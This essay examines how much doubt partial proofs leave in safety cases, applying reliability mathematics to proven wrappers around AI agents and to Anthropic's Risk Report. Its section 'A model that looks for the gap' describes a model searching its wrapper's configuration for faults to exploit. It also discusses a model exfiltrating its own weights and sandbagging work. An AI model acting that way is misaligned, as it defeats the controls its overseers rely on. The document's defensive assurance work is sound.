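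So far, the programme's results are mostly preparatory, and ARIA has not reported a physical system that runs under a proven limit on the probability of harm. ARIA lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, which are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models and specifications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* reports a method, published in 2026, for coordinating large numbers of small devices on a power grid within the network's limits. The same team demonstrated that AI data centres could help stabilise a grid's frequency.

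The first evidence from the new direction will probably concern software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), ARIA offered teams £2.5–3.5 million each in 2026 to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, and £2–3 million for another team to attack those components. By November ARIA had not announced the winners, but it had opened a further call. Teams under that call will work in eight-week sprints, and the attackers will test each finished system.

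## How much doubt a partial proof removes

The guarantee from a proof can fail in practice because the specification, an assumption or the trusted base is wrong. The residual doubt is the probability that this happens. Anyone who approves a deployment needs at least a rough estimate of this doubt and of the risk that remains once the proven component is in place. Researchers in nuclear and aircraft safety have worked out simple formulas for this. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, so an assessor with a residual doubt of 1% considers the guarantee 99 times as likely to hold as to fail.

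### A tiny failure rate and a small doubt

Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a program fails on at most one request in a million. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed in *Confidence* that the chance of failure on the next request could still be about one in a hundred.

Write the engineer's confidence as 1 − *x* and the claimed limit as *y*. If the claim is true, the program fails with probability *y* at most. If the claim is false, the engineer has said nothing about how bad the program is, so in the worst case it fails every time. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives:

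```
(1 - x) × y  +  x × 1  =  x + y - xy
```

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.000001, the result is 0.01000099. Almost all of it comes from *x*, the doubt about the claim. If the engineer improved the program until *y* was zero, the result would still be 0.01.

An expert could support the claim that a program fails on at most one request in 1,000 with 99.9% confidence that it never fails, or with 99.91% confidence that it fails on at most one in 10,000. A target of one in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely to claim that much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

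The worst case is pessimistic, since the first test would probably catch a program that failed on every request. If the engineer could show that the claim was wrong by at most a factor of 100, the result would fall to about two in a million. But such a limit is hard to defend, particularly for a proof. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that knowing a proof was wrong would not tell us whether the true failure rate was high or low. When the caller of the payment function sends pounds instead of pence, the function wrongly approves every invoice between £100 and £9,950.

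### A backup that may have no faults

A residual doubt of 1% can be good enough if the proven component is a backup, though it would be far too high if that component were the only protection. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and it was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

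With two ordinary systems, an assessor cannot multiply the failure probabilities to find how often both fail together. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if their failures on the hard demands are unrelated, both fail on a hundredth of those, which is one demand in 10,000. Multiplying the two overall failure probabilities would give one in a million.

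Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the backup. Instead of its failure rate, they use its probability of fault-freeness, the degree of belief that it contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. Let *p* be the probability that the main system fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the backup has a fault. Both systems can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. If we assume, pessimistically, that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does, then:

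```
probability that both fail on a demand  ≤  p × q
```

Multiplying is valid here because a fault is a property of the whole backup, not of one demand. A hard demand makes the main system more likely to fail but does not put a fault in the backup. Independence requires that learning the backup has a fault does not change the probability that the main system fails on this demand.

A valid proof does not make *q* zero, because *q* includes doubt about the specification. Littlewood and Rushby count a backup as fault-free only if it meets the safety requirements that should have been specified. They also extend the model to a complex system that runs continuously while a simple monitor checks it. This arrangement is closer to an AI agent in a deployment wrapper.

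### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action, such as a payment above its limit, in one of every 10,000 tasks. A proven wrapper should refuse it. The assessor has 1% doubt about the specification, 2% about the configuration and 0.1% about the platform (the compiler, operating system and hardware). These numbers are invented, though Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 0.01% and 1% credible for well-verified software.

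Adding the three doubts gives 3.1%, which is an upper bound however the doubts are related. The total would be 3.08% if they were independent, and 2% if the smaller problems occurred only together with a wrong configuration. Adding doubts is less suitable for a long argument, because fifty assumptions at 1% each add up to 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts for general use, partly because it gives very low confidence in the top claim of a large safety case. They still use it where a claim needs every one of its supporting claims, as the wrapper's guarantee does.

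Over *n* tasks, the model makes at least one attempt with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of a breach is at most *q* times this:

| Number of tasks | Chance of a breach without the wrapper | With the wrapper, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3.1% |

The wrapper reduces the risk by a factor of about 32 in every row. The last row also shows the advantage of having no faults over catching most forbidden actions. A monitor that catches 96.9% of forbidden actions and misses the rest at random has a 3% probability of allowing a breach over 10,000 tasks, which is not much worse than the wrapper. Over a million tasks, the monitor's probability rises to 95%, while the wrapper's stays at 3.1%, because a wrapper without faults never lets a forbidden action through.

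A limit of 100 tasks reduces the wrapper's figure from 3.1% to 0.03%. Over a hundred such periods in a row, or 10,000 tasks, the figure rises to 2% unless somebody learns or changes something between periods. If an audit after the first 100 tasks were certain to find and correct any wrong configuration, the figure for all 10,000 tasks would fall to about 0.7%. Frequent changes can have the opposite effect. If engineers reconfigured the wrapper every 100 tasks, with a new 2% chance of a mistake each time, the probability of a breach caused by a wrong configuration would have no ceiling below 100% and would reach about 86% over a million tasks.

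The table counts violations of the wrapper's rule, which may not match the harm people care about. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in 1997. One of its monitors treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, as its designers had specified, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. A payment limit is also only a rough stand-in for "no harmful payments", however low *q* is.

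### When the assessor is unsure of both numbers

An assessor never knows *p* and *q* exactly, and mistakes about them have very different effects. If the model attempts a forbidden action in one task in 1,000, ten times as often as the assessor thought, the figure for 10,000 tasks rises from 2% to 3.1%. If *q* is ten times the assessor's estimate, the figure rises to 20%.

The two estimates may also be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the developer is equally likely to be careful or careless:

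| | Attempts per task, *p* | Chance of a faulty wrapper, *q* | *p* × *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.00002 | 0.2% | 0.04 in a million |
| Careless developer | 0.00018 | 6% | 10.8 in a million |
| Average | 0.0001 | 3.1% | 5.4 in a million |

Multiplying the average *p* by the average *q* gives 3.1 in a million. The average of *p* × *q* is 75% higher because a bad model and a bad wrapper tend to occur together.

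Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability *C* for causes that would defeat both systems at once, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. The bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*. If *C* is one in 100,000, *p* is one in 1,000 and *q* is one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. Even if *p* and *q* were both one in 10,000, the bound could not fall below *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never assume a probability below one in 100,000 for common causes. For an AI agent, one common cause might be using the same language model to write the wrapper's specification and to run inside the wrapper, since it could misread a rule the same way both times.

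Another method makes no assumption about how the two estimates are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that *p* is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *q* is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. But by the formula for *x* and *y*, the remaining 15% doubt means the overall chance of failure could still be as high as 15%. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues were still working on the link between the two estimates.

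### A model that looks for the gap

The independence condition is plausible for a model that makes occasional mistakes, because those mistakes are unrelated to faults in the wrapper. But it is false for a model that looks for faults and acts only when it finds one.

Suppose such a model reads the wrapper's configuration files. In the 96.9% of deployments without a gap, it never attempts a forbidden action. In the other 3.1%, it attempts one in every 310 tasks on average. Its overall average is still one attempt per 10,000 tasks, but now every attempt succeeds. On any single task, the chance of a breach is the same as without a wrapper. Over 100 tasks, the chance of at least one breach is 0.86%, which is 28 times the figure in the table and almost as high as the 1% without a wrapper. The wrapper would log no refused requests, so the company might conclude that the model was safe.

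A short time limit therefore helps much less against a model like this. The 3.1% ceiling still holds, because even a hostile model cannot get through a wrapper that has no fault. But it holds only if the assessor counted faults that are almost never triggered by accident, such as the overflow in the payment function, because a hostile model could trigger them on purpose.

The ceiling also applies to only one deployment. If 100 companies each configure their own copy of the wrapper, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaving a gap, the chance that at least one copy has a gap is 87%. A model that could test every copy would probably find one.

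### What testing can establish

When the acceptable failure rate is very low, a company can't avoid these doubts by testing the finished system, because the tests would take far too long. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t* hours without failing. The probability that it will run for at least another *s* hours without failing is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without one.

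*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) makes a similar calculation for a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Correcting bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as its first six bugs were removed. Its developers would have had to find 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. The most frequent faults show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in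 5,000 years of running.

A payment check is easier to test than a flight computer because it can answer thousands of requests a second. Three million requests without a failure would give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in a million. However, this applies only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and a hostile model can choose requests that don't. Three million random amounts would probably miss the overflow, because only one amount in 43 million triggers it.

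One way round the limits of testing is to estimate the probability that a component has no faults. If a component has a 97% chance of having no faults, it has at least a 97% chance of never failing, however long it runs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this lifetime freedom from failure as one of two reasons to use such probabilities. The other concerns systems that have a backup.

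Tests can still reduce the residual doubt. Suppose testers send the wrapper 1,000 forbidden requests and it refuses them all. If the only plausible fault let through 1% of them, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and little of the 3.1% would remain. If the fault let through only one request in a million, the doubt would hardly change. Tests are therefore good at ruling out large gaps, such as an open network connection, while a proof can rule out small ones.

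### Why proof and testing can share a doubt

If a proof and testing each leave a 10% doubt about a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby allow the two doubts to be multiplied, leaving 1%, only when they are independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the source gives 90%. Together they give 99.5% if the doubts are independent, but only 95% if the analysis rules out nothing that the tests had not already ruled out.

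Proof and testing often depend on the same understanding of the requirements. A proof checks the program against a specification, and tests check its answers against expected ones, which somebody may have worked out from the same specification. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the specification is wrong and misleads both methods, and a separate 5% chance of a problem with each method. Either method alone then leaves nearly 10% doubt. Using both leaves 5.2%, whereas multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give about 1%.

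Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled this situation in detail for a program that passes both its proof and its tests. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. They also found cases in which a successful proof lowers confidence. A simple example shows how this can happen. Take 1,000 programs, all intended to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000:

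- For 900 of them the specification is right. Of these, 450 have no faults, 360 have faults so rare that they are safe enough, and 90 are unsafe.
- For the other 100 the specification is wrong. Half of these programs are safe enough and half are unsafe.

Suppose that tests catch every unsafe program if the specification is right, and none if it is wrong. After testing, 910 programs remain and 50 of them are unsafe, so the doubt is 5.5%. Suppose also that every program passes a proof against a wrong specification, but only fault-free programs pass against a right one. The proof then removes 360 programs with rare faults but none of the 50 unsafe ones, so the doubt rises to 9.1% (50 of 550). A successful proof here makes it more likely that the specification is wrong, in which case the tests would have missed any unsafe program.

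Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens with real experts and real systems. The assumption that every program passes against a wrong specification is deliberately pessimistic, since a failed proof often exposes a mistake in the specification. Engineers can make the assumption less likely to hold by deliberately adding faults to the code and checking that the proof then fails. They can also keep the two kinds of evidence separate by deriving the tests independently, as RATP did on line 14.

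### Objections to the numbers

Some engineers reject probabilities for software because a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that the uncertainty is about which inputs cause failures and when those inputs will arrive. Uncertainty about a specification is different, because the specification is already either right or wrong, but an assessor who does not know which still has to decide whether to deploy.

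A more serious objection is that nobody has a reliable way to measure such doubts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on some methods of predicting software reliability, for lack of confidence in their results. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar statement in a draft of DO-178B, the aviation standard. They replied that a safety analysis that assigns numbers to everything else cannot reasonably exempt the software. If the numbers for the software are too uncertain, that is a reason to design the larger system so that it does not need extremely reliable software.

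Experts also disagree. When Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a nuclear safety function, three gave it a very high failure rate and the other nine were much more optimistic. The group was about 90% confident that the function would fail on fewer than one demand in 100, yet its beliefs implied an average failure rate of about one in 100. This disagreement is a good reason not to trust a single expert's estimate, but the experts might not have noticed how far apart they were if they hadn't used numbers.

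*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests putting probabilities on the claims in an AI safety case using a variation of the Delphi method, in which experts compare their estimates and revise them. It also recommends that outsiders look for flaws in the argument, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Outside review is particularly important for estimating the doubt that remains after a partial proof, because the estimate can include only problems that somebody has thought of.

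Precise numbers can hide a problem that people would otherwise discuss. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers worried about seals in cold weather while managers relied on estimates that understated the risk. Words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) had already argued that confidence cannot be reduced to one measurement. They now want assessors to check the logic of a safety case and try to refute it before calculating anything.

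The calculations are most useful for comparing options, because a comparison can be right even when every number is off by the same factor. In the 10,000-task example, removing all doubt about the platform would lower the chance of a breach only from 1.96% to 1.90%. Halving the doubt about the configuration would lower it from 1.96% to 1.33%. Unless the assessor has the proportions badly wrong, the company should check its configuration before it pays for a proven compiler.

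## Where a proof belongs in a safety case

Doubts about a proof belong in the safety case's written argument, where other people can examine and weigh them. Engineers often draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, smaller claims supporting it, and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

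### One theorem among six claims

Take the invoice assistant whose payment function allows £1,000 in any 24 hours and whose bank credential lasts 72 hours. The claim at the top is that the assistant cannot spend more than £3,000 before the credential expires. Six smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| By its own clock, the function approves at most £1,000 in any 24 hours and nothing after the expiry time | The theorem | The function's developer |
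| The limit counts every kind of payment the company cares about | An accountant's review | Finance |
| The program on the server behaves like the one in the theorem | A record of the exact version, and tests of the compiled program | The release engineer |
| The clock is right | Constant comparison with two other clocks | Operations |
| The function handles one request at a time, and its log survives a restart | Tests that send simultaneous requests and cut the power | Operations |
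| The assistant has no other way to pay | A search of its passwords, company cards and network connections | Security |

The proof supports only the first row. The other rows are claims that the proof, or anyone relying on it, would otherwise assume. In GSN, assumptions have their own symbol and need no evidence. An engineer who records "the clock is right" as an assumption can end the argument there, but would have to support it if they wrote it as a claim.

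Drawing the structure also shows which assumptions a claim does not need. The table omits the suppliers' account numbers because the £3,000 limit holds even if every payment goes to the wrong company. A claim that the assistant pays only real suppliers would need evidence about those numbers.

### A proof beside tests on NASA's drones

NASA engineers use a language called Copilot to write monitors, small programs that watch a vehicle during flight and raise an alarm when something is wrong. A compiler turns each monitor into a C program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez et al., 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, which proves that this particular C program behaves as the monitor prescribes. The team finished the tool in just under a year. They didn't have the time or money to prove the whole compiler correct, as CompCert's developers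 did for theirs.

One CopilotVerifier example is a thermostat monitor that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 °C and off when it is above 21 °C. The C program keeps the five temperatures in an array and overwrites the oldest with each new reading. CopilotVerifier first proves five goals, one for each number in the array, to show that the array and the monitor agree at the start. It then assumes they agree at an arbitrary moment and proves that they still agree after the next reading, and that the program and the monitor switch the heating in the same circumstances. This takes another 44 goals, 30 of which state that the program stays within the bounds of the array.

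The tool can print each goal with an English description and the formula the solver proved. An engineer can place these goals under the claim "the C program behaves like the monitor", so that an auditor can follow the argument down to individual formulas. Scott and colleagues still planned to work with auditors on the format, so it is not yet clear whether auditors will find this evidence convincing.

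Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with verified monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying the monitors, the team combined the proof that the C code was correct with tests and measurements of how much time and memory the monitors used, and random tests for crashes. This evidence could not establish that the monitors watched for the right dangers, which Scott and colleagues treat as a separate question called validation.

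The tool also leaves some assumptions to its users. If a monitor adds 1 to a sensor reading, the sum could overflow, and the proof fails. The user can then tell the tool to assume that the reading never reaches the largest possible integer. The tool doesn't check whether this holds for the real sensor, so each of these assumptions should become a claim in the safety case. The compiler settings should be covered by a claim too, because CopilotVerifier analyses code compiled without optimisation, but users may turn optimisation on for the version used in flight.

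### Recording reasons for doubt

A safety case diagram can look tidy and still contain a bad step. Suppose the operations team supports the claim about the payment function's clock by showing that the clock is never more than a minute wrong. The theorem needs stronger evidence than this. If the clock is a minute slow when the company issues the credential and a minute fast three days later, the function can approve £1,000 immediately and another £1,000 after about 24 hours, about 48 hours, and 71 hours and 58 minutes. By the function's clock, these payments are exactly 24 hours apart, so it never counts two of them together. The assistant has then spent £4,000 before the credential expires, although the theorem and the evidence about the clock are both true. The company can repair the argument by making the function count payments from the past 24 hours and two minutes.

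Safety engineers call a recorded reason for doubt like this a defeater. The clock problem casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. A defeater can also cast doubt on the evidence itself, for example if the search for other ways to pay left out the expenses system. Or it can contradict a claim directly, as a bank statement showing £1,200 of payments in one day would.

Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases. It requires a justification at each step for why the larger claim must be true if all the smaller claims are. It also separates what a piece of evidence shows from what the argument uses it for. For example, "the checker accepted this file on 3 November" is a measurement, used to support the useful claim that "the function enforces the limit". If the specification is weak or the file is the wrong one, the measurement could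 be correct and the useful claim false.

Reviewers then look for defeaters and investigate each one. If a defeater is right, the engineers change the system or the argument, though the company may knowingly accept a minor one as a residual risk. If it is wrong, it stays in the safety case with the reason for rejecting it, so the next reviewer does not have to investigate it again. Bloomfield and Rushby want the process to continue until the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change their decision. That is a high standard, and whether a case meets it depends heavily on who looked for defeaters.

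### Proving a component or formalising the argument

*Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), a survey by the safety researcher Patrick Graydon, questions proposals to write the entire safety case in formal logic and have a computer check that each step is valid. Graydon accepts that engineers can sometimes prove that source code meets a formal specification. But he is not sure that formalising the argument around the code would improve that argument, or that any improvement would outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that fewer people could review the argument, because many of those who understand the risks cannot read formal logic. He suggests experiments to settle the question.

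A formal check can miss ambiguity in the words it formalizes. Suppose the security team writes that the assistant is "isolated", meaning it cannot reach the internet, and the finance team uses the same word to mean it cannot pay anyone except through the payment function. If an engineer turns both into the symbol *isolated*, a computer will accept the inference from the first claim to the second. But the assistant may still be able to make payments through the expenses system on the company's own network. An accountant who read the two sentences in English would be more likely to notice the error.

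This objection applies much less to the proof about the payment function. A program has an exact meaning, or can be given one by its developers, whereas "no other way to pay" is about a company's habits, contracts and forgotten passwords. A safety case can therefore contain a proven component while the rest of its argument is in ordinary language. Bloomfield and Rushby also keep their claims in natural language, but they want the steps between claims to be logically valid.

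Software can still help with parts of the argument that depend on a precise model. Software could trace commands through the Little Bird's design because the connections were already in a formal model, and nobody had to translate a judgement about risk into logic.

### What should end a guarantee

The £3,000 limit comes with an expiry date, but several events could make it unreliable sooner. Each affects different claims:

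| Event | Claim in question | Who renews it |
|---|---|---|
| A new language model | No other way to pay, if the evidence was that the old model failed to find one | Security repeats the search |
| A new tool for the assistant | No other way to pay | Security checks what the tool can reach |
| A changed configuration | Any claim that depends on the setting | The person responsible for that claim |
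| A failed monitor, such as the clock comparison | The clock is right, even if it still is | Operations, after checking the period without monitoring |
| The expiry date | The whole £3,000 limit | The manager who approved the deployment |

Changing the model doesn't affect the theorem. This is useful because, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out, many companies depend on models from outside suppliers, who may update them without notice. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, such a company cannot freeze the system it assessed, but it can arrange its argument so that as few claims as possible depend on which model is running.

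Whoever renews the guarantee also has to copy the function's existing log into the new version. If the company issues a new credential on Thursday morning and starts the function with an empty log, the assistant can spend £1,000 just before the change and another £1,000 just after it. Each version of the function would satisfy its theorem, but the company would lose £2,000 within minutes.

Adding a proven component to a system can invalidate older evidence about it. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that handled simulated customers of a phone company. One rule said that the agent must not restore a line after seeing that the contract had ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes because it checked only the outcome.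 A gate in front of the agent's tools would have refused all 30 calls. Huang can therefore state the rule as an exact guarantee for an agent with the gate, provided that every relevant call goes through the gate and the gate keeps a record of what the agent has seen.

The agent had also kept seven other rules in all 456 runs. Those results do not apply to the version with the gate, because nobody has recorded what the agent does after a refusal. It might, for example, tell the customer that the line is working again. Huang's "assurance ledger" lists the two versions separately and marks the other rules as having no evidence for the version with the gate. A company that adds a proven wrapper should repeat its tests of the agent with the wrapper in place.

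Someone also has to notice when a claim is no longer valid. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors can test this by changing a tool's permissions or cutting off a source of monitoring data and waiting to see who reacts. For example, if the security team searches for new payment routes every night, a route that opens just after the search stays unnoticed for almost a day.

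The delay can be far longer. Anthropic took about seven months to learn that a supposedly offline cybersecurity test in January 2026 had been connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and staff came across them only while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

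Dykstra argues that people have to decide in advance what an agent may do, and that the agent should not control the tests or logs by which others judge it. An assistant should therefore never renew its own guarantee. If nobody renews the guarantee in time, the assistant's credential should stop working. For an invoice assistant, this causes little disruption because the invoices can wait for a person.

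### Proofs in current AI safety cases

Proofs have a small place in the published guidance for AI safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists formal methods as one of seven families of evidence. It also sorts claims into assertions, constraints and capabilities, and a claim about a spending limit would most naturally be a constraint.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can handle general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing concerns about whether these methods are practical for much simpler software. Their example goal structure covers two dangers: models that help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. None of its evidence is a proof, but a proof could support one item, an access rule like those that Cedar enforces. The rule allows only identified organisations to fine-tune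 the model (train it further on their own data).

They also criticise AI developers for arguing that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft manufacturers test their products too, but their safety cases also rely on decisions made throughout design. A proven wrapper fits this older practice well, since engineers have to decide early that every payment will go through one function.

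Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a structured argument than most such documents. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, which are in effect defeaters. One is that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes. This would not affect a proof about a wrapper, because such a proof holds however the model behaves.

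Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the review's conclusions did not change before publication.

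Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a claim like that becomes harder to support with each stronger model. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Safeguards will therefore have to carry more of the argument, and some of them are conventional software. A comparison with the claims about misalignment shows where proofs could help:

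| Anthropic's claim | Could a proof strengthen it? |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | No, this depends on tests of the models |
| Unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely | No, nobody has a specification for it |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some situations | Partly, where they rely on sandboxes and access rules |
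| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour | Partly, for the same reason |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | No, this is a judgement about what people have thought of |

Even among the safeguards, a proof would leave a lot uncovered. For example, one of Anthropic's subclaims concerns models that deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks. The model might be allowed to submit each piece of work, so a wrapper would have no forbidden action to block.

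Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a better candidate. Suppose the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and a program is proven to let at most 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre. In 30 days a thief could copy at most 300 gigabytes, even if the thief is the model itself. But if the company renews the guarantee every month without counting what has already left, the thief could have all the weights after 100 days. The safety case would also need evidence that no other connection exists, that nobody can carry a disk out of the building, and that a compressed or incomplete copy would be of little use.

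The R&D section of Anthropic's previous risk report illustrates a weakness that no proof could fix. It relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

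Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. A proven limit on outgoing data would be one such claim. An outside evaluator could rerun the proof checker without seeing confidential transcripts, but would still have to visit the data centre to check that no second cable carries data out.
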